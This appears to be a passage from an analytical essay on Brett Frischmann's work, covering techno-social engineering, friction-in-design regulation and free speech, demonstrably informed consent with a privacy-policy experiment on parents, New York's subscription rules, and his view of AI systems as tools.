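The third test concerns rationality, meaning choosing whatever best serves your goals. People usually show that they are human through bias, or because they care about what a choice means as well as what it gets them. Frischmann and Selinger imagine a perfect detector of such departures from rationality, and then a workplace arranged so well that the staff stop making them. Work there is safer and more productive, and nobody has to take the job. They leave open whether the workers have lost anything. They think it may matter whether the effect ends when people leave work or stays with them, but they note that even a lasting improvement in judgment might be in a person's interest. They are less concerned with any one nudge than with the combined effect of many, and at that level they don't think it matters whether governments or companies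 do the nudging.

They give the "I agree" button as an example of where people would routinely pass this test, although they had not formally run the experiment. The example is awkward because someone clicking the button isn't calculating anything, and clicking without thought just happens to be what a perfect calculator would do. An observer who sees only the click can't tell a considered policy from a reflex, which is the difference they care about most.

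The fourth test is about common sense, the everyday knowledge and skills that nearly all adults share. In the example, Alice falls asleep in a taxi and gets out, half awake, in the wrong place. She could read the street signs or ask a passerby, but these days she will probably take out her phone. When one of the authors asked about Alice on Facebook and Twitter, many people suggested ordering an Uber. Several comments went by before someone expressed surprise that nobody had told her to ask for help.

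The phone may well be the best solution. But Frischmann and Selinger argue that people develop common sense by facing the same problems and talking about them, so a device that removes a problem also removes a chance to learn. If technology solved every everyday problem, people would lack the part of common sense that involves solving them. Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge that this last step needs more explanation. A reviewer told them that with GPS she now drove to places she would not have been confident visiting before, and had to cope with whatever she found there. In her case, technology had created new common sense as well as replacing the old kind.

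Some philosophers would add that Alice has lost nothing, because a tool she relies on for thinking is part of her mind. Frischmann and Selinger accept that tools can extend a mind, but they ask who else is using the connection between the person and the tool. A company that runs a navigation app can change Alice's route, or the advertisements along it, while she walks, whereas nobody can use a paper map to steer her after she has bought it.

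Frischmann's 2020 essay *Reversing Turing* gives a more domestic example. Annoyed by birthday notifications from Facebook, he changed his birthday on the site to a random date in midsummer. Six months later the greetings flooded in again. Most of the senders had never known the real date, but two were close relatives who did. He wondered whether the relatives had trusted the prompt over their own knowledge, a tendency called automation bias, and whether this was a single mistake or a sign of something larger.

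Their greetings were much like those a program would send, so the light turns yellow. Two messages aren't enough to turn it red. The relatives may have replied without thinking, or they may have noticed the date and welcomed an excuse to write. A birthday wish on the wrong day does no harm in itself. The second step would be to find out whether people who rely on Facebook to remind them of birthdays pay less attention to one another.

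### The freedom to be off

That second step needs some standard of what is worth keeping. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, a chapter adapted from the book, Frischmann and Selinger distinguish being human from sharing in humanity, which they define as a set of shared ideals about who people are and hope to be. Slavery can take away a person's humanity in this sense, but she is always human and always deserves respect. Each generation inherits these ideals and the institutions that support them, and has a duty to pass them on. Frischmann and Selinger base this duty partly on Abraham Lincoln's 1838 speech about preserving the country's political institutions.

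Frischmann and Selinger call humanity a shared resource, and in a footnote they credit Frischmann's 2005 essay on shortsightedness for the passage about inheritance. So the connection with his earlier work is explicit, but it is mainly the idea of a duty to future generations. They don't apply the three criteria for infrastructure to humanity, or study the rules by which a particular community looks after it, as knowledge commons researchers would.

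To test whether happiness could be the standard, Frischmann and Selinger start with the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined machine, which would give you any experience you wanted, for life. They believe that most people would refuse to plug in, even if life on the machine felt identical to life off it, because people value free will. In their own version, Experience Machine n.0, sensors and software cover the Earth and keep everyone as happy as possible at the lowest cost. The cheapest way to do this might be to give people wants that are easy to satisfy. Individuals no longer choose whether to plug in, so the decision is whether to build such a world for everybody, including people not yet born.

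Frischmann and Selinger would not build it, and they defend two freedoms that it would destroy. The first, the freedom to be off, is freedom from programming, conditioning and control by others. The second, freedom from "engineered determinism", is the ability to form your own beliefs and aims. For the children with activity watches, the freedom to be off would have meant at least being able to take the watch off.

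Frischmann and Selinger put the question to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who disagreed with them and replied that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy, which he regards as a means to an end. They answer that people have different and justifiable ideas of a good life, and that a world that confines everyone to one of them resembles a state that imposes a religion. This will persuade readers who value choice for its own sake, but Singer's point is that happiness could outweigh choice.

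They add that majority support for the machine wouldn't justify building it, since technology shapes what people want. They also recognize that past generations shaped the attachment to free will, so knowing where a preference came from isn't enough to decide which preference to trust. In a footnote, they concede that the decision might be very difficult if the only alternative were the world as it is now. They think people can build something better than either the machine or the present world.

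### Who is doing the engineering?

In *Humanity’s Halting Problem*, Adam Riggio (2018) admired the book's description of what happens when people click "I agree," but disliked its talk of a slippery slope. He argued that the image makes the outcome look like a feature of the terrain and hides the companies that shape it for profit. He preferred the image of a path of least resistance, in which firms make daily tasks easier, people naturally take the easier way, and the firms profit. He also thought Frischmann and Selinger should have asked why a contract keeps its authority when nobody has read it, which would have led them into the long history of agreement as a source of legitimacy in Western political thought. He thought their proposed remedies were either too weak or too briefly worked out.

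Frischmann and Selinger partly answer the first point in the book. They describe the organizations that make and use smart technology as the leading techno-social engineers, but warn against blaming them alone, because people also buy the devices, click the buttons and post pictures of their children. The school cases support this. Profit explains why a company sells fitness trackers, but the school district wanted them because it was worried about obesity. Riggio's approach is more useful for online contracts, because anyone who wants to change the page has to know who designed it and who gains from the data.

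A reviewer, in a piece republished by LSE Business Review, praised the book for making the spread of technology seem less natural and less benevolent, but wondered whether a new humanism was the best response. The reviewer suggested that posthumanist thought, which tends to question sharp divisions between people and their tools, might offer better strategies. Frischmann and Selinger themselves allow that the line between humans and machines may be fuzzy, move over time or even be an illusion, but they assume for their purposes that it exists. A reader who rejects the line could still ask what the students at Oral Roberts lost when they stopped keeping journals.

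## Slowing people down by design: contracts, consent and AI, 2020 to 2026

Riggio was dissatisfied with the remedies in *Re-Engineering Humanity*, but Frischmann has since developed one of them at length. He and Selinger had suggested that courts stop enforcing contracts people accept automatically, and ask instead for evidence that the customer had thought about the main terms. To get that evidence, a website would have to slow the customer down. In Speculative Friction's undated interview *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, Frischmann calls the book a diagnosis and "pro-social friction" his response to it.

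### Speed bumps on roads and screens

Frischmann and Susan Benesch, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, give the fullest account of the idea in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023). They use "friction" to mean resistance that makes an action slower or more difficult, and "friction-in-design" to mean resistance built in for a purpose. Frischmann used to say "friction-by-design," but the law professor Paul Ohm persuaded him that the phrase was confusing, because privacy is the goal of "privacy-by-design" while friction is a means to other goals.

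Frischmann and Benesch use the speed bump as their model. Drivers who take one too fast get a jolt and may damage their cars, so most slow down. Research in many countries has found lower speeds and fewer pedestrian injuries. Speed bumps also delay ambulances and jolt cyclists who weren't speeding. To compare measures that slow people down, Frischmann and Benesch ask what kind of resistance each one creates, how that resistance affects people, how the design produces it, what it is for, when it applies and who decides.

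A CAPTCHA, the small puzzle that a website sets to keep out automated programs, resembles a police sobriety checkpoint more than a speed bump, because visitors have to pass a test before they can go on. WhatsApp instead limits how widely users can forward messages, a restriction it introduced after false rumors of child kidnapping spread on the service in India and led to lynchings in 2017 and 2018. A message already forwarded at least five times can now go to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70%, but the figure covers true messages as well as false ones.

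Companies also use friction for their own benefit. Frischmann found that an iPhone user could turn on location tracking for the whole phone with one touch of a button, which showed green. Turning it off meant touching the button, getting a warning and confirming the choice in red text. Apple later added finer controls for individual apps. Frischmann and Benesch want regulators to be able to require friction in some places and limit this lopsided use of it in others. They admit that nobody knows how well many of the measures work. TikTok's warning about sensitive videos, for example, may make some people more eager to watch.

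Frischmann and Ohm have developed the related idea of a governance seam, a boundary between systems or groups where someone can apply a rule. A CAPTCHA creates a seam because it enforces a rule that lets humans in and keeps bots out, while a speed bump doesn't because it acts directly on everyone who drives over it. Designers who try to connect everything seamlessly remove places where a community could decide what to let through.

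### The free speech problem

In the United States, many rules of this kind would face a challenge under the First Amendment. If a law singles out speech for its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A law that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech faces an easier test. The government must justify it without reference to content, tailor it narrowly to a significant public interest, and leave people ample other ways to communicate. For example, a city can ban megaphones at three in the morning, regardless of what the speaker says.

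Frischmann and Benesch argue that legislators could write many friction rules to meet the easier test. They start from *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), in which the Supreme Court upheld a parade licensing rule challenged by Jehovah's Witnesses who had marched without a license. The Court reasoned that civil liberties depend on public order. Frischmann and Benesch see such cases as mainly about reach, the power to put a message in front of other people, including some who don't want it.

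They use Frischmann's work on shared resources to mark the limits of the approach. Rules about time, place and manner can deal with crowding and conflicts between different kinds of users. Such rules handle spillovers from what people produce with the resource poorly, because the government would nearly always have to look at the content.

Frischmann and Benesch give examples that range from modest to deliberately extreme. A government could require other messaging services to limit forwarding as WhatsApp does. It could make social networks delay messages by minutes between strangers and by seconds between acquaintances, with no delay for close friends. It could also delay all international internet traffic by five seconds. They concede that two of their examples have no political chance and would probably fail in court even under the easier test. A government would struggle to explain, for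 instance, why it had chosen five seconds rather than two.

The law professor Ellen Goodman was more doubtful. A Senate bill had proposed research, and then regulation, on measures such as screen-time alerts and prompts before sharing. Goodman suggested that even these measures, which apply regardless of what a post says, would probably not survive a First Amendment challenge. Companies could also argue that the design of their platforms is their own speech. Frischmann and Benesch reply that courts have protected some software features as speech, but that this protection can't cover every design decision. In their view, a privacy menu is part of a transaction with the user, so requiring gray buttons instead of green and red ones is not like telling a painter which colors to use.

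That reply is more convincing for menus than for messages. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law that looks neutral still faces strict scrutiny if its purpose concerns content. A forwarding limit depends only on the number of forwards, but Frischmann and Benesch list the spread of false information among the government's reasons for having one. If a legislature gave that reason, a court could apply strict scrutiny. Defending the limit as a cap on volume would be safer.

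### From clicking to understanding

Frischmann and Benesch think that friction in online contracts might not raise a First Amendment question at all. Frischmann also worked on friction in contracts with Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who in 2013 had called for more friction in computing. *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design* (Frischmann and Vardi 2025) proposes abolishing one-click contracts, which Frischmann had earlier analyzed as techno-social engineering. They argue that companies use digital contracts too often and for too many things because showing the same terms to another million customers costs almost nothing.

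Contract law traditionally holds customers responsible for reading what they sign. Frischmann and Vardi consider this unfair when the company has designed the page to be clicked through, and they would instead give the company a duty to teach customers. Nancy Kim, who reviewed the article favorably in Jotwell, pointed out that this would make it more expensive for companies to add terms simply because they can. She also found the proposal consistent with recent decisions in which judges looked at a website's design to decide whether a contract existed.

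The legal standard they propose, demonstrably informed consent, would require whoever asks for consent to have reliable evidence that the other person understood the important terms. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (2026), Frischmann and Sarah Rajtmajer, an information scientist at Pennsylvania State University, apply the standard to personal data. They point out that companies already use the necessary tools in online ethics training, where employees study material and then answer questions about it. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) explains that European law already makes companies prove that a person consented, but that this mainly means proving the act of consenting rather than the person's understanding.

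Nobody would have to understand every clause, so someone must decide which terms matter. If the company decides, it can ask easy questions about harmless terms. Ma and colleagues accept that regulation may determine which terms matter in some cases, and the standard would probably need such regulation to be credible.

### Two other answers to the same problem

Consent can make a wrongful act permissible, as when an invitation turns a trespasser into a guest. The philosopher Heidi Hurd called this "moral magic." Privacy scholars widely agree that a click on an unread policy shouldn't have this effect, but they disagree about what to do.

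Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, treats most consent in privacy law as a fiction and doesn't expect that to change. He would still let the law recognize this consent, but would give it less force and place duties on the companies that rely on it. Frischmann and Rajtmajer object that the law would still be changing people's rights without their actual consent. They want the law to change those rights only when people intend to agree and understand what they are agreeing to. Solove's approach has the practical advantage of protecting people who never learn the terms. Theirs is more principled, but it depends on getting ordinary people to understand a policy in a reasonable time.

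In *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, Bougiakiotis (2026) argues that people who understand what they are consenting to can still expose others by sharing their own data. Someone who uploads an address book, for example, hands over the details of friends who haven't agreed. Bougiakiotis argues that even perfectly rational people would free-ride on one another's privacy and leave everyone worse off. He would therefore abolish consent as a basis for using data but keep people's individual rights over their data.

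Frischmann cannot easily reject this argument, because it is close to his own theory of spillovers. Even when people understand what they are agreeing to, their consent doesn't account for the effects on everyone else. Demonstrably informed consent could still be one condition among several, but other rules would have to protect third parties.

### An experiment with 293 parents

Ma and colleagues, including Rajtmajer and Frischmann, tested whether design can produce the understanding that the standard requires. They recruited American parents of children aged three to eight and asked them to imagine that their child wanted to use KidsZone, a learning app the team adapted from public code. Each parent saw the same privacy policy in one of six randomly assigned designs and had to scroll to the end, then took a six-question quiz without being able to look back. Passing required a score of at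 least 80%, which meant five correct answers.

The plainest design showed the policy as ordinary text. One version highlighted the key statements, which contained the answers to the quiz, and another added short explanations in simple language. Two more designs split these versions into six sections and kept parents on each section for at least five seconds. The last design showed parents the plain policy followed by seven illustrated slides, each also shown for at least five seconds.

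| Design | Parents | Passed first quiz | Median time on policy | Found the time a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46 | 17.4% | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
| Highlights | 47 | 19.1% | 8 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlights and explanations | 48 | 20.8% | 39 seconds | 40.8% |
| Timed sections with highlights | 49 | 30.6% | 55 seconds | 24.5% |
| Timed sections with highlights and explanations | 55 | 14.5% | 51 seconds | 43.6% |
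| Plain text, then timed slides | 48 | 41.7% | 70 seconds | 31.2% |

The slides did best, but the evidence that they beat plain text is weak. With six designs, some of the many possible pairs will differ by chance. After the team corrected for this, no design was reliably better than plain text. The only reliable difference between two designs was between the slides and the timed sections with explanations, which had the lowest pass rate although they combined the most features. Average scores didn't differ reliably across the six groups.

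The slides may have worked because parents saw the key terms twice. Each slide also showed a question about one term and its answer, which is close to coaching for the quiz. The experiment can't separate these effects from those of the pictures or the enforced wait.

Parents overestimated how well they understood the terms. In the plain-text group, 81.5% said they understood them, more than four times the share who passed. The hardest question in every group was about disputes, which the policy sent to binding arbitration instead of court. Only 32.4% of parents got it right the first time.

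In the three designs with explanations or slides, parents who failed the quiz learned which answers were wrong, reviewed the material and retook the same quiz. They could consent only if they passed. Of the 113 who retook it, 66.4% improved. Some of the improvement may have come from eliminating wrong answers. Most questions had four choices, so guessing among the remaining three would fix only about a third of the mistakes. Parents fixed between 45% and 52%, depending on the design, so some of them had probably learned something.

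Although scores improved, only 29 of the 113 reached 80% on the second attempt. Including the parents who passed the first time, 67 of the 151 people in these three designs qualified to consent. A law that set this threshold and allowed two attempts would have stopped the other 84, more than half, from consenting. Ma and colleagues don't propose 80% as a legal standard, but the result shows how much a regulator's choice of threshold could affect how many people could consent.

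In the other three designs, parents could consent whatever their score. Of those who failed the quiz, 97.3% consented, compared with 96.9% of those who passed. Ma and colleagues see this as a gap between recorded agreement and demonstrated understanding. But the low scorers had seen the correct answers after the quiz and before they decided, so some may have known more when they agreed than their scores suggest.

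The near-identical rates also raise a question about Frischmann's proposal, because understanding the terms seems to have made no difference to what parents chose. A defender of the standard can answer that it is meant to make consent genuine, and that informed people are free to agree. But the result doesn't support the hope that better understanding will push companies toward better terms. The decision was hypothetical, though, and parents might be more careful if a real app put their child's data at stake.

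The median parent spent 122 seconds on the plain text and its quiz, and 152 seconds on the slides and their quiz. Ordinary websites have no quiz, so a more realistic comparison is between 10 seconds for the text alone and 152 seconds for the slides and quiz. Retaking the quiz added a median of between 66 and 143 seconds. Such a delay may be reasonable for a children's app that collects personal data, but few people would put up with it on every website they visit.

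The burden may also be larger than the survey suggests. Of the 1,207 people who began the study, 914 didn't finish. Most left near the beginning, but if friction drove some of the others away, the survey missed the people who disliked it most. The quiz tested parents minutes after they saw a single policy, so it doesn't show whether they would remember the terms later.

### Click to cancel, and click to join

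In April 2026 Frischmann, Rajtmajer, Selinger and Vardi took the argument to New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which had proposed a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel. Most of the comments on DCWP's *Cancellation of Subscriptions* (2026) came from residents who were delighted with the proposal. The four agreed that cancelling should be as easy as signing up, but objected that signing up was far too easy and that the rule did not address this. They asked the city to make sign-up harder and to require evidence that customers understood the important terms.

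They also warned that the rule could backfire. Customers might feel adequately protected when they weren't, use the right to cancel less over time, and come to see one-click agreements as normal. Their comment offers no evidence that any of this would happen, and they conceded that the short-term gain might be real.

The city adopted the final rule in July, effective October 1, 2026. Businesses that break it owe customers restitution and face fines starting at $525 per violation. According to DCWP's *Mamdani Administration Announces Landmark Consumer Protection Rules to Ban Subscription Traps* (2026), the rule requires clear disclosures and simple cancellation, and should save New Yorkers between $21.5 million and $162.5 million a year. The announcement mentions no check on whether customers understand what they are signing up for, although Frischmann and his coauthors had told the city that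 disclosure followed by a click was not enough.

### AI systems as tools

Frischmann's views on AI follow the same line. In the interview with Speculative Friction, he calls it a mistake to think of an AI system as a partner, because that credits it with a will it doesn't have. He says he doesn't regard his phone, his calculator or the temperature knob on his stove as partners either. (He puts his pet on the same list, which is odd, since a pet plainly does want things.)

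Frischmann says that if an AI system is "mimicking empathy, that should scare you, not reassure you," because someone designed it to imitate empathy for a purpose the user may not share. He would worry, for example, about a chatbot that comforts a lonely person and keeps that person subscribed. The argument applies whether or not machines can have a will.

He also expects people to lose skills they hand over. His example is students who use ChatGPT to write their essays, and he finds it unsurprising that their existing skills could waste away or new ones fail to develop. He gives no evidence for this in the interview, and the effect probably depends on how students use the tool, since a student who asks for criticism of a draft still has to write the draft.

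Frischmann helped organize the Frictional AI workshop, on using friction to keep people mentally engaged when they make decisions with AI systems. The workshop treated these systems as tools that form part of how people think. One of its concerns was automation bias, which Frischmann had suspected in his relatives' birthday greetings. He wants doctors to keep using their own expertise when an AI tool helps them take notes during a visit. He points to work by Federico Cabitza, Chiara Natali and their collaborators on protocols that show people what kind of decision they are making and what they can contribute to it.

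Frischmann doesn't want friction everywhere, and notes that nobody puts speed bumps on highways or every five yards along a street. He also criticizes haste more generally, saying in a podcast quoted in Stanford CIS's *Friction, Consent, and the Illusion of Choice* that people put too much emphasis on building new things and too little on maintaining existing infrastructure.

Frischmann also suggests that an AI chatbot could help with consent by translating terms of service into plain language. This might make the duty to teach much easier to meet. But a customer who accepts the chatbot's summary without checking it is deferring to a machine, and the company that wrote the terms may also have supplied the chatbot. A quiz based on the same summary wouldn't test customers on anything the summary left out.
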